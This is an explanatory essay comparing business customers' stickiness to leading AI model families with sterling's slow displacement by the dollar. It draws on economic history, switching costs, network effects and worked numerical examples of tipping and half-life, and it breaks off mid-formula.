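# How long a leading AI model family keeps its business customers after a rival overtakes it, compared with sterling's displacement by the dollar

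## What does it mean for a leading currency or AI model family to be displaced?

Sterling, the British pound, was the leading currency of world trade and finance in the nineteenth century. The US dollar replaced it, but only well after the US economy had become larger than Britain's. In *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?*, Chitu, Eichengreen and Mehl (2012) report a conventional estimate of 30 to 70 years for this delay, depending on the measure, but argue that the real delay was shorter.

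Companies that buy artificial intelligence now face a somewhat similar choice. Many have built products and office routines on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a handful of developers sell the best ones. When a rival releases a better model than the leading developer's, each customer has to decide whether to switch. The leading supplier to businesses has already been overtaken.

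"Displaced" can mean several things, and how many years displacement takes depends heavily on which meaning is used. With both currencies and AI model families, the incumbent, meaning the one most used at the start, stays in wide use after a challenger has become better on fundamentals. These fundamentals include the size and trade of the economy behind a currency, and for an AI model they are the quality of its work and its price. If the same forces kept users in place in both cases, sterling would provide a long record for forecasting the AI market, which is only a few years old.

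### What a reserve currency does

A reserve currency is a foreign currency that central banks hold to back their own money and make payments abroad. The St. Louis Fed's *The U.S. Dollar’s Role as a Reserve Currency* (2026) calls these holdings "rainy day funds for governments". If a country's export earnings collapse, its central bank can draw on its stock of dollars to pay foreign fuel suppliers who want dollars. If investors are dumping the country's own currency, the central bank can sell dollars and buy that currency to support its price. The IMF's *Official Reserve Assets and Other Foreign Currency Assets (Approximate Market Value)* (2011) lists both purposes, along with maintaining confidence in the currency, and counts as reserves only assets that the monetary authorities control and can use readily.

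Central banks hold most of their foreign exchange reserves in government bonds and other safe securities that they can sell quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, dollar securities made up about 57% of the world's reserves, or $7.4 trillion. The euro's share was about 20%, the yen's 6% and the pound's 5%.

An international currency is used for more than reserves. Exporters write invoices in it, banks finance shipments in it and governments borrow in it. The ranking of currencies can differ from one use to another, so a claim that a currency leads should specify the use. In currency trading, the dollar leads the euro by about three to one, much as it does in reserves. According to the St. Louis Fed, the dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign exchange transactions in 2025 and the euro on one side of 29%. (Each transaction involves two currencies, so these percentages add up to more than 100.)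 But the euro has a larger share of trade invoicing than the dollar, according to Chatham House's *The dollar will decline, not fall* (2026), largely because euro-area countries trade so much with each other.

### What a company buys when it buys an AI model

A model family is the line of AI models that one developer sells under one name and updates over time. OpenAI sells GPT, Anthropic sells Claude and Google sells Gemini. A family usually has several members at different prices. The GPT-5.6 models that Amazon began offering in July 2026, for example, were Sol for hard reasoning, Terra for everyday work, and Luna for fast, cheap tasks in large volumes (Amazon, 2026). New versions arrive every few months. A company that moves from one version of GPT to the next has changed models but stayed in the family, much as a central bank that swaps an old US Treasury bond for a new one still holds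 dollars.

Companies pay for these models in a few different ways, and the way they pay affects what leaving looks like.

The simplest purchase is a seat, which lets one employee use the developer's application. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists a standard seat at $25 per user per month, or $20 with annual billing. Programmers who want to put a model inside their own software buy metered use instead. Their program sends text to the model and receives text back through an API (application programming interface, a connection between two pieces of software). The developer charges for text sent and received by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. At those rates, sending the model a research paper of 125,000 tokens costs 50 cents,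 and a 750-word summary costs another 2 cents.

Some contracts charge for both seats and usage. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes a plan in which a company pays an annual fee for each seat and then for every token its staff use.

The remaining route is through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing power. Amazon's Bedrock service offers OpenAI's models alongside those of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others, with one set of security controls. Customers can count spending on OpenAI's models toward what they have already committed to spend with Amazon. Similarly, eligible Microsoft customers can pay for Claude out of an existing commitment to Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

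If a company decides a rival family is better but has bought seats on Anthropic's self-serve enterprise plan, it cannot remove them before the annual term ends, so its departure may not appear in Anthropic's accounts until many months after the decision. A company that pays by the token can send its next request to the rival without cancelling anything. If a company buys both families through Amazon, Amazon still bills it after it switches.

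This makes churn, the share of a supplier's customers who cancel in a given period, an awkward measure for AI, because many companies can use two or more rival suppliers at the same time (multihoming). A firm that keeps fifty Claude seats but moves nine tenths of its metered work to GPT doesn't count towards Anthropic's churn, although Anthropic has lost most of the work. Central banks likewise hold several currencies at once, and few people would call a bank a loyal holder of sterling after it cut the currency from 60% of its reserves to 10%.

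### Network effects, switching costs and inertia

Why would anyone stay with something worse? Economists have two main explanations, and people often run them together.

A network effect, also called a network externality, is a gain to each user from other people using the same thing. The standard example is a telephone, which becomes more useful with every additional person one can call. The gain can also be indirect. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the example of computer hardware, whose owners benefit when more people buy the same machine because programmers are then encouraged to write more and better software for it.

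A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to change supplier, regardless of what other users do. The paperwork for moving a bank account is one example. Klemperer traces such costs to investments that a customer makes in one seller and would have to make again with the next, such as the hours spent learning a software package.

One way to tell switching costs from network effects is to ask whether a user could switch successfully without others doing the same. A bank customer can change banks by filling in forms, regardless of where the neighbours bank. But if telephone networks don't connect to each other, a subscriber who moves to a new one will find it useless until friends and relatives join too. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that switching costs give a seller power over buyers who have already signed up, while network effects mean that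 those buyers give the seller power over other people.

Inertia is the tendency of one period's shares to resemble the previous period's, whatever the cause. For example, most households have the same mobile operator this year as last year. Changing may be a nuisance, which would be a switching cost. The operator may offer free calls between its subscribers and have the whole family on it, which would be a network effect. Or it could still be the cheapest, so nobody has any reason to leave. The record of who uses which operator looks the same in all of these cases, so a slow-moving share is poor evidence for any one of them.

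Two markets whose customers are equally slow to switch today may have quite different futures, depending on whether switching costs or network effects keep them from leaving. If the cause is switching costs, one would expect customers to leave gradually, each when a contract ends or when the better product becomes worth the trouble. With network effects, each user's choice depends on what that user expects others to choose, and expectations can change quickly. In Klemperer's words, "a network that looks like succeeding will as a result do so". Economists call this tipping. Such a market could stay still for years and then shift almost at once, or it could shift early if users find a way to coordinate on the better product.

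### A lag needs two dates

The lag is the time between the challenger becoming better than the leader and becoming more widely used. Both comparisons need a stated measure, because the length of the lag depends on the measures chosen.

Chitu and colleagues give several possible starting points for measuring the dollar's lag: when the American economy became larger than Britain's, when American foreign trade surpassed Britain's, or when the United States became the leading creditor. The lag could end when the dollar passed sterling in central bank reserves, in trade credit, or in international bonds. These choices give nine possible lags for a single historical episode, which makes a range as wide as 30 to 70 years less surprising.

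For an AI model family, displacement might start on the day a rival scores higher on a public test, offers equal quality for less money, or does better in a particular company's own trial. It might end when the rival has more paying companies, seats, tokens or revenue. The lag from test scores to revenue and the lag from price to number of customers measure different things, so there is no single lag.

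The end date is the crossover, the date at which the challenger's share of use first exceeds the incumbent's. The lead in share can change hands again after that, and so can the lead in quality. A model developer can lose its quality lead in spring and regain it with a new release in autumn, before most customers have finished testing the rival, whereas one economy rarely overtakes another and falls back within a year. When a developer regains its lead this quickly, there is a start date but no end date, and the customers who stayed were arguably right to do so.

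Even a precise measure of displacement can change when no one has left. In a St. Louis Fed example, a country holds 1 billion dollars and 1 billion euros when a euro costs $1. The dollar then falls until a euro costs $1.10, which lowers the dollar's share of the portfolio from 50% to 47.6% even though the central bank has sold no dollars.

Price cuts have a similar but larger effect on AI spending. Anthropic charges $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for the older Claude Opus 4.1. A company that moved the same number of tokens from that model to Opus 5.5 would cut its bill by 73% without leaving Claude, but in a survey of spending it might look like a customer who was leaving.

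Use can also shift to places that the usual figures don't cover. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) describes governments moving dollars from central bank reserves into state banks and pension funds. Japan's public pension fund, for instance, has $986 billion in foreign assets, nearly as much as the government's $1.1 trillion of reserves. Official reserve figures exclude these holdings. Similarly, a count of only the bills an AI developer sends directly to customers misses its sales through cloud providers.

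### Losing first place, losing customers and becoming minor

Displacement can mean three things. The incumbent can lose first place to a rival with a larger share, its number of customers can fall, or it can shrink to a minor role in which most users no longer need to consider it. These can happen decades apart, and in a growing market the incumbent can lose first place without losing customers.

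The following figures are invented. They assume, for simplicity, that each company uses only one model family.

| Stage | All business customers | Incumbent's customers | Incumbent's share | Challenger's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 200 |
| Incumbent loses first place | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 1,500 |
| Incumbent loses customers | 4,000 | 700 | 17.5% | 2,400 |
| Incumbent becomes minor | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 3,000 |

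Between the first two rows, the incumbent's share falls by half, but its customer count rises by 300. All of the original 600 customers may have stayed while the challenger won most of the new ones. If so, the change of leader doesn't show how fast existing customers leave a worse product. The incumbent's customer count falls only between the second and third rows, and it is still higher in the third row than in the first.

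Sterling went through these stages slowly. Chatham House notes that it still had a meaningful global role decades after the dollar had definitively surpassed it. The pound's present 5% of reserves is closer to the last row of the table. Someone who asks how long sterling "lasted" could reasonably mean until the dollar overtook it or until its share became small. The same choice arises with AI. A developer's investors may care most about first place, while a company that depends on the developer's models may only need to know that the developer will stay in business and keep improving them.

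### Half-life

Losses often have no clear end date, and then it helps to state a speed. The half-life is the time after which half of an original share or customer base is gone. Suppose a supplier keeps a fraction r of its customers each period. After one period it has r of them left, after two periods r × r, and after n periods rⁿ. Setting rⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r) periods

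where ln is the natural logarithm. If the supplier keeps 80% of its customers each period, so that r = 0.8 and churn is 20%, the half-life is −0.693 / −0.223, or about 3.1 periods. Multiplying it out gives the same result: 51% of the customers remain after three periods and 41% after four. The length of the period matters as much as r does. With annual figures the half-life here is about three years, and with quarterly figures it is a little over nine months.

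The formula assumes that r stays constant, which is doubtful for two reasons. Customers with low switching costs probably leave first. Those who remain are harder to move, so r rises, and a half-life computed from the early losses is too short. Network effects lower r, because each departure makes the incumbent less useful to those who stay, and r may fall suddenly once enough customers have left.

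It also matters whether r is a fraction of the incumbent's market share or of its customers. In the invented example, the incumbent's share halved in one step while its number of customers grew by half. A half-life calculated from share would therefore suggest that customers were leaving quickly, even though the incumbent may not have lost any.

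## How long did the dollar take to overtake sterling?

Until about 2008, the usual answer was that sterling kept its lead until after the Second World War. This rested largely on the economist Robert Triffin's estimates, in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960), of the currencies central banks held between the wars. He put sterling's share of their foreign exchange at around 80% in 1928 and 70% in 1938. Later economists built on his work, including Menzie Chinn and Jeffrey Frankel, who suggested in 2008 that the dollar overtook sterling only after the war.

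According to Chitu and colleagues, the American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s, and the United States led the world in foreign trade by 1913 and was the leading creditor by the end of the First World War. If sterling stayed ahead until shortly after 1945, the dollar overtook it about 70 years after the American economy passed Britain's, and about 30 years after the United States took the lead in trade and lending.

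Much of this depends on Triffin's estimate that sterling made up 80% of central banks' foreign exchange. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2009), in *The rise and fall of the dollar*, point out that he gave neither a source nor an explanation. They also cite an older estimate that contradicts his. In 1928 the Federal Reserve Board guessed that foreign central banks held perhaps $1 billion in dollars. All central banks together held about $2.1 billion of foreign exchange. If 80% of that was sterling, only about $400 million was left for all other currencies, including the dollar.

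### What the central banks' ledgers showed

Between the wars, central banks published how much gold and foreign exchange they held, but not which currencies. Eichengreen and Flandreau therefore collected the breakdown from handwritten ledgers and typed accounting forms in the banks' archives. They obtained figures for 18 countries, with about 15 covered in any given year. Those countries held roughly three quarters of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Several central banks had kept valuing foreign money at 1914 exchange rates long after they had ceased to apply, so Eichengreen and Flandreau revalued the holdings at market rates where they could.

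The dollar passed sterling around 1924 in the combined reserves of Italy, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, four countries with unbroken records for the 1920s. Adding Austria, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Finland and Japan puts the crossover somewhere in 1924–26. This timing has some support from exchange rates, which *The Rise and Fall of Global Currencies over Two Centuries* (Vicquéry, 2022) uses to estimate the relative weight of the leading currencies since 1825. The paper also finds that the dollar temporarily overtook sterling in the mid-1920s.

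However, these nine countries do not include France, whose central bank was the largest holder of foreign exchange. In late 1926 and 1927 the Bank of France bought enormous amounts of foreign exchange to stop the franc from rising too far, and it ended up with about half of all central banks' holdings. Its records by currency start in 1928, when it held slightly more sterling than dollars, enough to put sterling back in first place worldwide. The Bank of France then exchanged sterling for gold, and from 1929 the dollar led again.

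The sample also leaves out Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, which kept all their reserves in sterling, and Eichengreen and Flandreau found no material for Germany, Canada or Argentina. A fuller sample could move the crossover by a few years, but it seems unlikely to support Triffin's figure of 80%, since the countries already in the sample held so much of the total.

By 1929 the 16 countries with data held $1.9 billion in foreign exchange, about 97% of it in dollars and sterling. The French franc's share was only 0.2%, even after excluding the reserves of France, which would not hold its own currency as foreign exchange. Most central banks kept reserves in both New York and London. *The Rise and Fall of the Dollar* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 2008), an earlier working paper, described this sharing as similar to what central banks had done before 1914 and called the decades of dollar dominance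 after 1945 the anomaly.

The rapid growth of central banks' foreign exchange holdings probably helped the dollar. Many governments believed that gold was running short, and at a conference in Genoa in 1922 they agreed that central banks should hold foreign currencies alongside it. Foreign exchange rose from about 20% of total reserves in 1913 to 42% in 1927–28. Some of the new dollars came from American loans. European borrowers did not spend all the proceeds on imports, and their central banks acquired part of the rest. A central bank buying foreign exchange for the first time could choose dollars without selling any sterling. The dollar could therefore take first place even if few holders abandoned sterling, much as a supplier can lose first place in a growing market while keeping its customers.

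### Sterling's return in the 1930s

In September 1931 Britain stopped converting pounds into gold at a fixed price, and the pound fell. Central banks that still held sterling lost money. The Bank of France, which had not managed to sell all its sterling in time, became technically bankrupt and needed new capital from the government.

At this point, many of sterling's holders sold their dollars as well and bought gold. Foreign exchange fell from 36% of total reserves in 1929–30 to 19% in 1931 and 8% in 1932. In 1933 the United States devalued the dollar too. Central banks held much less foreign exchange for the rest of the decade, and more of it was in sterling than in dollars.

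The pattern differed by region. Scandinavian central banks had leaned towards sterling throughout the 1920s, and when they rebuilt their reserves in the 1930s they at first held no dollars at all. This is not very surprising, since they belonged to the sterling area, a group of countries with close monetary ties to Britain. But the central banks of Austria, Czechoslovakia and Romania also chose sterling when they began to rebuild, even though they had held more dollars than sterling for most of the period after 1924. Spain and Colombia kept mainly to dollars. As war approached, the Scandinavians moved back towards the dollar, and they held most of their reserves in dollars by the time it broke out.

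The Federal Reserve's guess for the late 1920s and Triffin's estimate for 1938 were therefore about right, but Triffin's figure for 1928 was wrong. Eichengreen and Flandreau suspect that people familiar with the late 1930s assumed the 1920s had been similar.

The dollar first led in 1924–26, but sterling later regained the lead, which makes the end of the lag harder to date. If the lag ends only when the dollar took the lead for good, the date falls around the Second World War, and the conventional account needs much less correction. Some recent writers still use such a date. Phenomenal World's *The Dollar's Dominance* (2026) dates the only change of leading currency in two centuries to after the war. Chatham House also says the dollar did not definitively surpass sterling until then, though it accepts that the two were close rivals in the 1920s and 1930s.

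The first crossover seems more informative about how long users stay with something worse. The dollar lost its lead in the 1930s as American banks failed and, from 1933, a dollar bought less gold, not because users drifted back to sterling out of habit. It is at least doubtful that the dollar was still the better currency for a central bank to hold, so the 1930s can't simply be counted as more years of delay.

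### Trade credit and bonds

Central bank reserves could be a special case. A central bank has good reason to hold several currencies, whereas an exporter gains more from using the same currency as its trading partners. If network effects kept sterling in place anywhere, they should have done so in trade. *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 2010) therefore examines how merchants financed their shipments.

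An exporter has to buy materials and pay bills before the customer pays for the goods. Before the First World War, an American exporter typically took the shipping documents to his bank and received the money at once. His bank then drew a bill on a London bank with which it had an arrangement. The London bank "accepted" the bill, promising to pay it when it fell due, and the bill was then called a banker's acceptance. Because the goods and both banks backed it, investors were willing to buy it, so the exporter's loan could be traded.

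London was very good at financing trade. Its merchant banks had correspondents all over the world, many investors bought the bills, and the Bank of England would take them if nobody else did. The bills were in sterling, even when they financed American exports. By 1912 the United States was the world's leading trading nation, but its banks provided almost no trade credit in dollars.

The dollar started from practically nothing in 1914, and by the late 1920s dollar and sterling acceptances were close to equal in value. Chitu and colleagues cite the study behind this comparison as showing that the dollar took the lead in the mid-1920s. That date is less well established than the near-equality, because the study's sterling series starts only in 1927.

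As in reserves, the dollar then lost ground to sterling in the 1930s. Sterling acceptances fell by half between 1929 and the middle of the decade, while the value of dollar acceptances had fallen by about 85% by 1935.

Chitu and colleagues added evidence on the bonds that governments sold abroad. They compiled annual figures for 33 countries from 1914 to 1946, using a 1948 United Nations volume that lists governments' foreign debts by currency. In 1929 these governments owed about $17 billion, roughly $10 billion of it in sterling and $7 billion in dollars. By 1931 sterling's share was 51% and the dollar's was 45%, but the gap had narrowed partly because sterling's devaluation reduced the dollar value of sterling debts. At constant exchange rates the dollar's share was about 40%.

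The dollar overtakes sterling in 1929 only if the sample's five Commonwealth countries (Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and South Africa) are excluded. Chitu and colleagues argue that political ties to Britain limited these countries' choice of currency. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a study of how quickly borrowers switch when they can, but their debts were still part of sterling's global use.

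Including France also distorts the figures. It owed almost 60% of all the dollar debt, largely because the United States had lent it money during the First World War. A country that borrows from an ally to fight a war is hardly choosing the dollar over sterling as a peacetime borrower would. France also owed about a third of the sterling debt, so excluding it reduces both totals, and both currencies still have large shares.

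Two further checks suggest that the date isn't just a result of which countries were in the sample. If every country counts equally, whatever the size of its debt, the dollar passed sterling in the mid-1920s. If the sample excludes the Commonwealth and every country that borrowed in only one of the two currencies, the dollar passed sterling in the late 1920s and never fell behind again.

In the main figures, which exclude the Commonwealth, sterling caught up with the dollar during the 1930s. About two thirds of outstanding foreign government bonds in dollars went into default, roughly twice the proportion of those in sterling. The Johnson Act of 1934 then barred governments in default from selling new loans in the United States. The dollar took a lasting lead in the early 1940s.

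### What American banks could not do before 1914

The United States had a larger economy than Britain for about forty years before foreigners began to use the dollar much. American law explains at least part of that delay, so the delay alone doesn't prove that inertia protected sterling.

The National Banking Act prohibited national banks from opening branches abroad. Some other institutions, such as trust companies, could open them, but few did. No federal law expressly authorised banks to accept bills, and the courts repeatedly ruled against banks that tried. The United States also had no central bank to buy acceptances when private investors would not.

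Sterling's share of known foreign exchange reserves fell from 64% in 1899 to 48% in 1913, according to estimates by the economist Peter Lindert that Eichengreen and Flandreau report. The French franc gained most of what sterling lost, mainly because Russia borrowed in Paris and kept some of its official balances there. So central banks were already diversifying away from sterling, though not into dollars.

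The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 changed all three American rules. It created a central bank with the power to buy acceptances, allowed national banks to open foreign branches, and authorised banks to deal in acceptances. War broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914 and disrupted lending from London, which gave the new market in New York an early opportunity. The Guaranty Trust Company, a New York bank that claimed to be first in the business, had $18.2 million of acceptances on its balance sheet that December.

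Before the war, good short-term business credit cost more in New York than in London, sometimes by two percentage points. By 1915 it cost about one point less, and New York never returned to its old disadvantage. The war alone would probably not have had such a lasting effect.

The Federal Reserve was also a very large buyer in the dollar acceptance market, which it had been set up to support. In early 1915 its Boston branch was buying acceptances that financed hides and wool from South America, a trade that European credit had financed until then. On average, the Federal Reserve held between a quarter and two thirds of all dollar acceptances, either for itself or for foreign central banks. In its 1923 minutes, its investment committee defended "a somewhat paternalistic attitude towards the market for dollar bills" on the grounds that sterling might otherwise drive them out. The Federal Reserve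 withdrew after the summer of 1931, and the market shrank to a fraction of its former size. The dollar's rise in trade credit therefore shows how fast a challenger can catch up when it has a powerful backer, which is not quite the same as how fast users will move on their own.

From 1914, the dollar took only about ten years to become at least sterling's equal, according to Eichengreen and Flandreau's work on trade credit. The right starting date depends on what one wants to predict. The forty years of restrictive banking law count when predicting how long a country with the largest economy must wait before its currency leads. They are mostly irrelevant to how long users keep an inferior product once they can buy a better one, because a merchant in 1900 had hardly any opportunity to finance a shipment in dollars instead of sterling.

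For companies choosing between AI model families, the later starting date is the closer comparison, because a rival's model is an alternative only once they can buy it. But there are two reasons for caution about the ten years counted from that date. First, the legal bars applied to trade credit and did not stop foreign governments from keeping reserves in New York. Canada's finance ministry did so before 1914, though probably no other government held significant balances there. Second, the war helped the dollar by disrupting sterling, so ten years could be too short a guide to peacetime.

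But the war also helped London in some ways. The British authorities closed or seized German banks' branches in London and Latin America, and British banks took over much of their business. The total assets of the three main British banks in Latin America rose from £69 million in 1913 to £125 million in 1921, after adjusting for inflation, while those of four German rivals fell from about £31 million to £10 million.

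### The lag depends on the dates

The table below shows the lags between the possible starting and ending dates. The calculations use 1875 for the 1870s, 1925 for the reserve crossover of 1924–26, 1942 for the early 1940s and 1946 for the conventional date. Each lag could easily be a few years longer or shorter.

| Starting date | First lead in reserves (1924–26) | First lead in bonds, outside the Commonwealth (1929) | Lasting lead in bonds (early 1940s) | Conventional date (just after 1945) |
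|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy becomes larger than Britain's (1870s) | 50 years | 54 years | 67 years | 71 years |
| US leads in foreign trade (1913) | 12 years | 16 years | 29 years | 33 years |
| Dollar acceptances become available (1914) | 11 years | 15 years | 28 years | 32 years |
| US becomes the leading creditor (1918) | 7 years | 11 years | 24 years | 28 years |

The last column reproduces the familiar range of 30 to 70 years. The archival evidence on reserves puts the end of the lag about 21 years earlier, which still leaves half a century when counting from the 1870s. Counting from 1914 instead removes another 39 years. So most of the difference between "70 years" and "about ten years" comes from a judgement about when the dollar became a real alternative, rather than from the new data.

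The ten-year estimate of the lag relies on that judgement. The judgement seems sound for trade credit, where the law had kept American banks out. It is weaker for bonds, because some foreign borrowers had reached the New York market earlier, including Switzerland, whose bonds were on sale there in 1899.

### Objections about gold and finance

Some economists have accepted the new dates but questioned how far they apply to later changes of leading currency. Atish Ghosh, Jonathan Ostry and Charalambos Tsangarides argued in 2011 that the period was unusual because gold made up about two thirds of international reserves. Gold plays only a small monetary role today. Kristin Forbes suggested in 2012 that the choice of an international currency now depends more on financial transactions and less on trade than it once did, which would make evidence from trade credit a poorer guide.

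Chitu and colleagues wrote their bond study partly to answer these objections. Foreign bonds are financial transactions, so they are directly relevant to Forbes's point. Gold also competed little with currencies in this market, since governments borrowed in national currencies and bonds in currency units of fixed gold content made up only about 3% of the total. Sterling and the dollar shared the bond market too, and the dollar first led there, outside the Commonwealth, only a few years later than it did in reserves.

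This is a good reply to Forbes, although international finance was much smaller then. The foreign public debt in the sample equalled about 4% of world output in 1929, while international debt securities equalled 17% at the end of 2010. The reply is only partly convincing on gold. The bond data show that the dollar could catch up with sterling where gold was not a serious competitor, but gold still affected reserves. Central banks could move out of both currencies and into gold in 1931 and 1932, and many did. The sudden swings in reserves during those years may therefore be a poor guide to a market in which customers have no such third option.

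### Why sterling lasted another thirty years

Sterling remained an international currency long after the dollar had passed it for good. Schenk writes in *The decline of Sterling* that many people predicted its demise after 1945, but that the process took thirty years. Historians had usually attributed the slow decline to Britain's efforts to prolong sterling's role for the sake of prestige, easier borrowing or the City of London. Schenk puts more weight on other countries, which had an interest in keeping sterling in use because the international monetary system was weak.

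Part of that interest came from the war, which left other countries with huge sterling balances by 1945. Chatham House points out that if they had all tried to sell, they would have destroyed much of the value of their holdings and destabilised the monetary system. Dollars were also scarce after the war, so governments could not easily replace their sterling.

Central banks in the leading industrial countries helped Britain manage sterling's decline. Phenomenal World, drawing on Schenk's research, describes a series of credits and swaps, in which central banks lend each other their currencies. In turn, Britain guaranteed the dollar value of other central banks' sterling reserves, which gave them less reason to sell quickly. With these arrangements, sterling's share of global reserves fell more predictably during the 1960s.

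British policy sometimes worked against sterling, however. In 1957 the Treasury restricted the use of sterling to finance trade between other countries. Banks in London responded by doing more of their international business in dollars, and the city remained a financial centre while sterling lost ground. The decline was also uneven. Sterling crises in 1949 and 1968 shook the system of fixed exchange rates, and in 1976 Britain needed an IMF bailout.

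In *Zombie International Currency*, Avaro (2021) uses new data on the reserves of European and sterling-area authorities and finds that sterling's postwar role as a reserve currency was limited to the sterling area. Britain had built that area as a captive market, and it used exchange controls, commercial threats and economic sanctions to constrain its members. On this view, sterling and the dollar did not really compete after 1945, because the countries that still held large amounts of sterling were not free to leave.

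Schenk and Avaro disagree about how willingly holders kept their sterling, but both accounts may be partly right, since the European and American central banks that lent to Britain were in a very different position from a sterling-area member facing sanctions. Neither account supports using these thirty years to measure how long people prefer a familiar currency when they are free to choose. Holders of sterling owned an asset that lost value if others sold first, whereas a company that pays for Claude or GPT by the token has no such asset to protect, so sending its next request to a rival does not reduce the value of anything it has already bought.

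## Why did sterling keep its place as long as it did?

Economists have usually attributed sterling's persistence to network effects, meaning that traders used sterling because other traders did. They have worked out in some detail how this could happen, but it is harder to show that it did, because British controls, political ties and habit would also have kept people using sterling.

If sterling kept its place mainly because of network effects, its history is a poor guide to how long an AI product will keep customers who gain little from others using the same product.

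### How heavy use makes a currency cheaper to trade

Some currencies become "vehicles", which people buy only to exchange for something else. Krugman (1984), in *The International Role of the Dollar*, explains why using trade between the Netherlands and Ecuador, which then used the guilder and the sucre. A Dutch company that wants to pay a supplier in Ecuador may have to wait a long time for someone who wants to exchange sucres for guilders, because hardly anyone trades the two currencies directly. Many people trade each of them for dollars, so buying dollars and then exchanging them for sucres can cost less than waiting for a direct trade.

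Currency trading costs fall as volume rises. If offers to trade arrive at random, doubling their number shortens the average wait. Banks can remove the wait by holding stocks of each currency. A bank in a busy market needs a smaller stock relative to its trade, so it can charge a smaller gap between its buying and selling prices.

Each payment that goes through dollars makes the dollar markets busier, and therefore cheaper for the next user. Krugman describes how this could spread a currency's use. Small countries first pay each other through the largest country's currency. As the markets in that currency grow, other large countries begin to use it to trade with the small ones, and perhaps eventually with each other. He suggests this might be how sterling became so dominant when Britain's economic lead was fairly modest. In 1913 Britain had about 16% of world trade, compared with Germany's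 12%, and only 14% of world industrial output, compared with 36% for the United States.

Some modern evidence supports this mechanism. Somogyi (2022), in *Dollar Dominance in FX Trading*, finds that trades move prices less when one of the two currencies is the dollar, which gives traders a reason to go through dollars when exchanging two other currencies. This suggests that heavy use can make a currency cheaper to trade, though it doesn't measure how large sterling's advantage was a century ago.

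*Vehicle Currencies and the Structure of International Exchange* (Krugman, 1979) had already examined how far such an advantage could protect a currency from a rival, using three imaginary countries, A, B and C. In one example, all three are equally important in world payments. Whichever currency people choose as the vehicle, the two markets that include it have a volume of 10 each, and the third market has a volume of 5. Trading through the vehicle is therefore cheapest, so people keep using it, and any of the three currencies could keep the role indefinitely.

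In another example, country A dominates world payments. When A's currency is the vehicle, its markets with B's and C's currencies each have a volume of 10, and the market between B's and C's currencies has a volume of 1. If everyone began using B's currency as the vehicle, the market between B and C would grow only to 2, while the market between A and C would still have a volume of 9. Traders would find A's currency cheaper to use and return to it.

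So network effects can preserve a vehicle currency only while the country behind it remains reasonably important. If that country's share of payments slowly declines, the currency largely keeps its role until the share reaches a critical level, then loses it abruptly. Krugman also points out that a temporary event can have permanent effects. A war might disrupt the old currency's markets for long enough that people get used to another one, and they may have no reason to go back when the war ends.

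### A worked example of tipping

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a user's gain from a currency is

a + b × (share of other users who use it)

where a is the currency's own merit and b is how much the user benefits from other people's use. Let a be 0 for sterling and 0.2 for the dollar, so the dollar has an intrinsic edge of 0.2. Everyone starts with sterling.

| Share of others using dollars | Gain from sterling, b = 0.5 | Gain from dollars, b = 0.5 | Gain from sterling, b = 0.1 | Gain from dollars, b = 0.1 |
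|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

If b, the benefit of using the same currency as everyone else, is 0.5, no one switches from sterling to the dollar on their own, because they would get 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though everyone would get 0.7 if they all switched together. Once more than 30% use dollars, each remaining sterling user does better by switching, and every switch makes the next one more attractive. If b is 0.1, each user gains by switching immediately, whatever the others do.

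More generally, if a share x of the others use dollars, the dollar is better when 0.2 + bx is greater than b(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

x > ½ × (1 − 0.2 / b)

The right-hand side is negative whenever b is less than 0.2, so network effects can trap users only if they are larger than the challenger's edge.

They can also produce a long delay. If the dollar's edge starts at zero and grows by 0.02 a year, people begin to leave sterling after five years when b = 0.1, but when b = 0.5 they stay for 25 years and then all leave. Sterling's share would be 100% for those 25 years, so it wouldn't show how close the market was to switching. An outside push could cause the switch much sooner. After ten years, when the edge is 0.2, a government would need to move just over 30% of users to the dollar for the rest to follow. The Federal Reserve's heavy buying in the dollar acceptance market after 1914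 may have been such a push.

Switching costs could also keep everyone in sterling. Suppose b is zero, so users don't care what others do, but changing currency costs each of them the equivalent of 0.25. That is more than the dollar's edge of 0.2, so again nobody moves. This market would look the same as the one with b = 0.5 until something moved a third of the users to the dollar. The other two thirds would then follow if network effects had kept them in sterling, but not if switching costs had.

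Real users differ, so a real switch would be less abrupt than in this example. Comparing b with the challenger's edge is still useful for AI, where b is what a company gains from other companies using the same model family. If that gain is smaller than the challenger's edge in quality, network effects alone would not delay the company's departure, though switching costs still might.

### Why people accept a currency at all

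*Toward a Theory of International Currency* (Matsuyama, Kiyotaki and Matsui, 1991) models two countries, each with a paper currency that is useless in itself. People produce one good and want to consume another, but they never meet anyone who both has what they want and wants what they have, so they need money to trade. They meet in pairs at random, and they meet compatriots more often than foreigners. It makes sense for them to accept a currency only if they expect to meet other people who will take it.

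The same two countries can settle into several arrangements. Each currency may circulate only at home, one may circulate in both countries, or both may circulate everywhere. Expectations partly determine which of these happens, but the sizes of the countries and the amount of contact between them limit which arrangements are possible.

Let n be the smaller country's share of the total population, and let m be the amount of each currency per person in its own country. Let β be how often two people from different countries meet, relative to two people from the same country. If people are very patient, the two currencies can remain purely local only while

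β < m × n / (1 − n)

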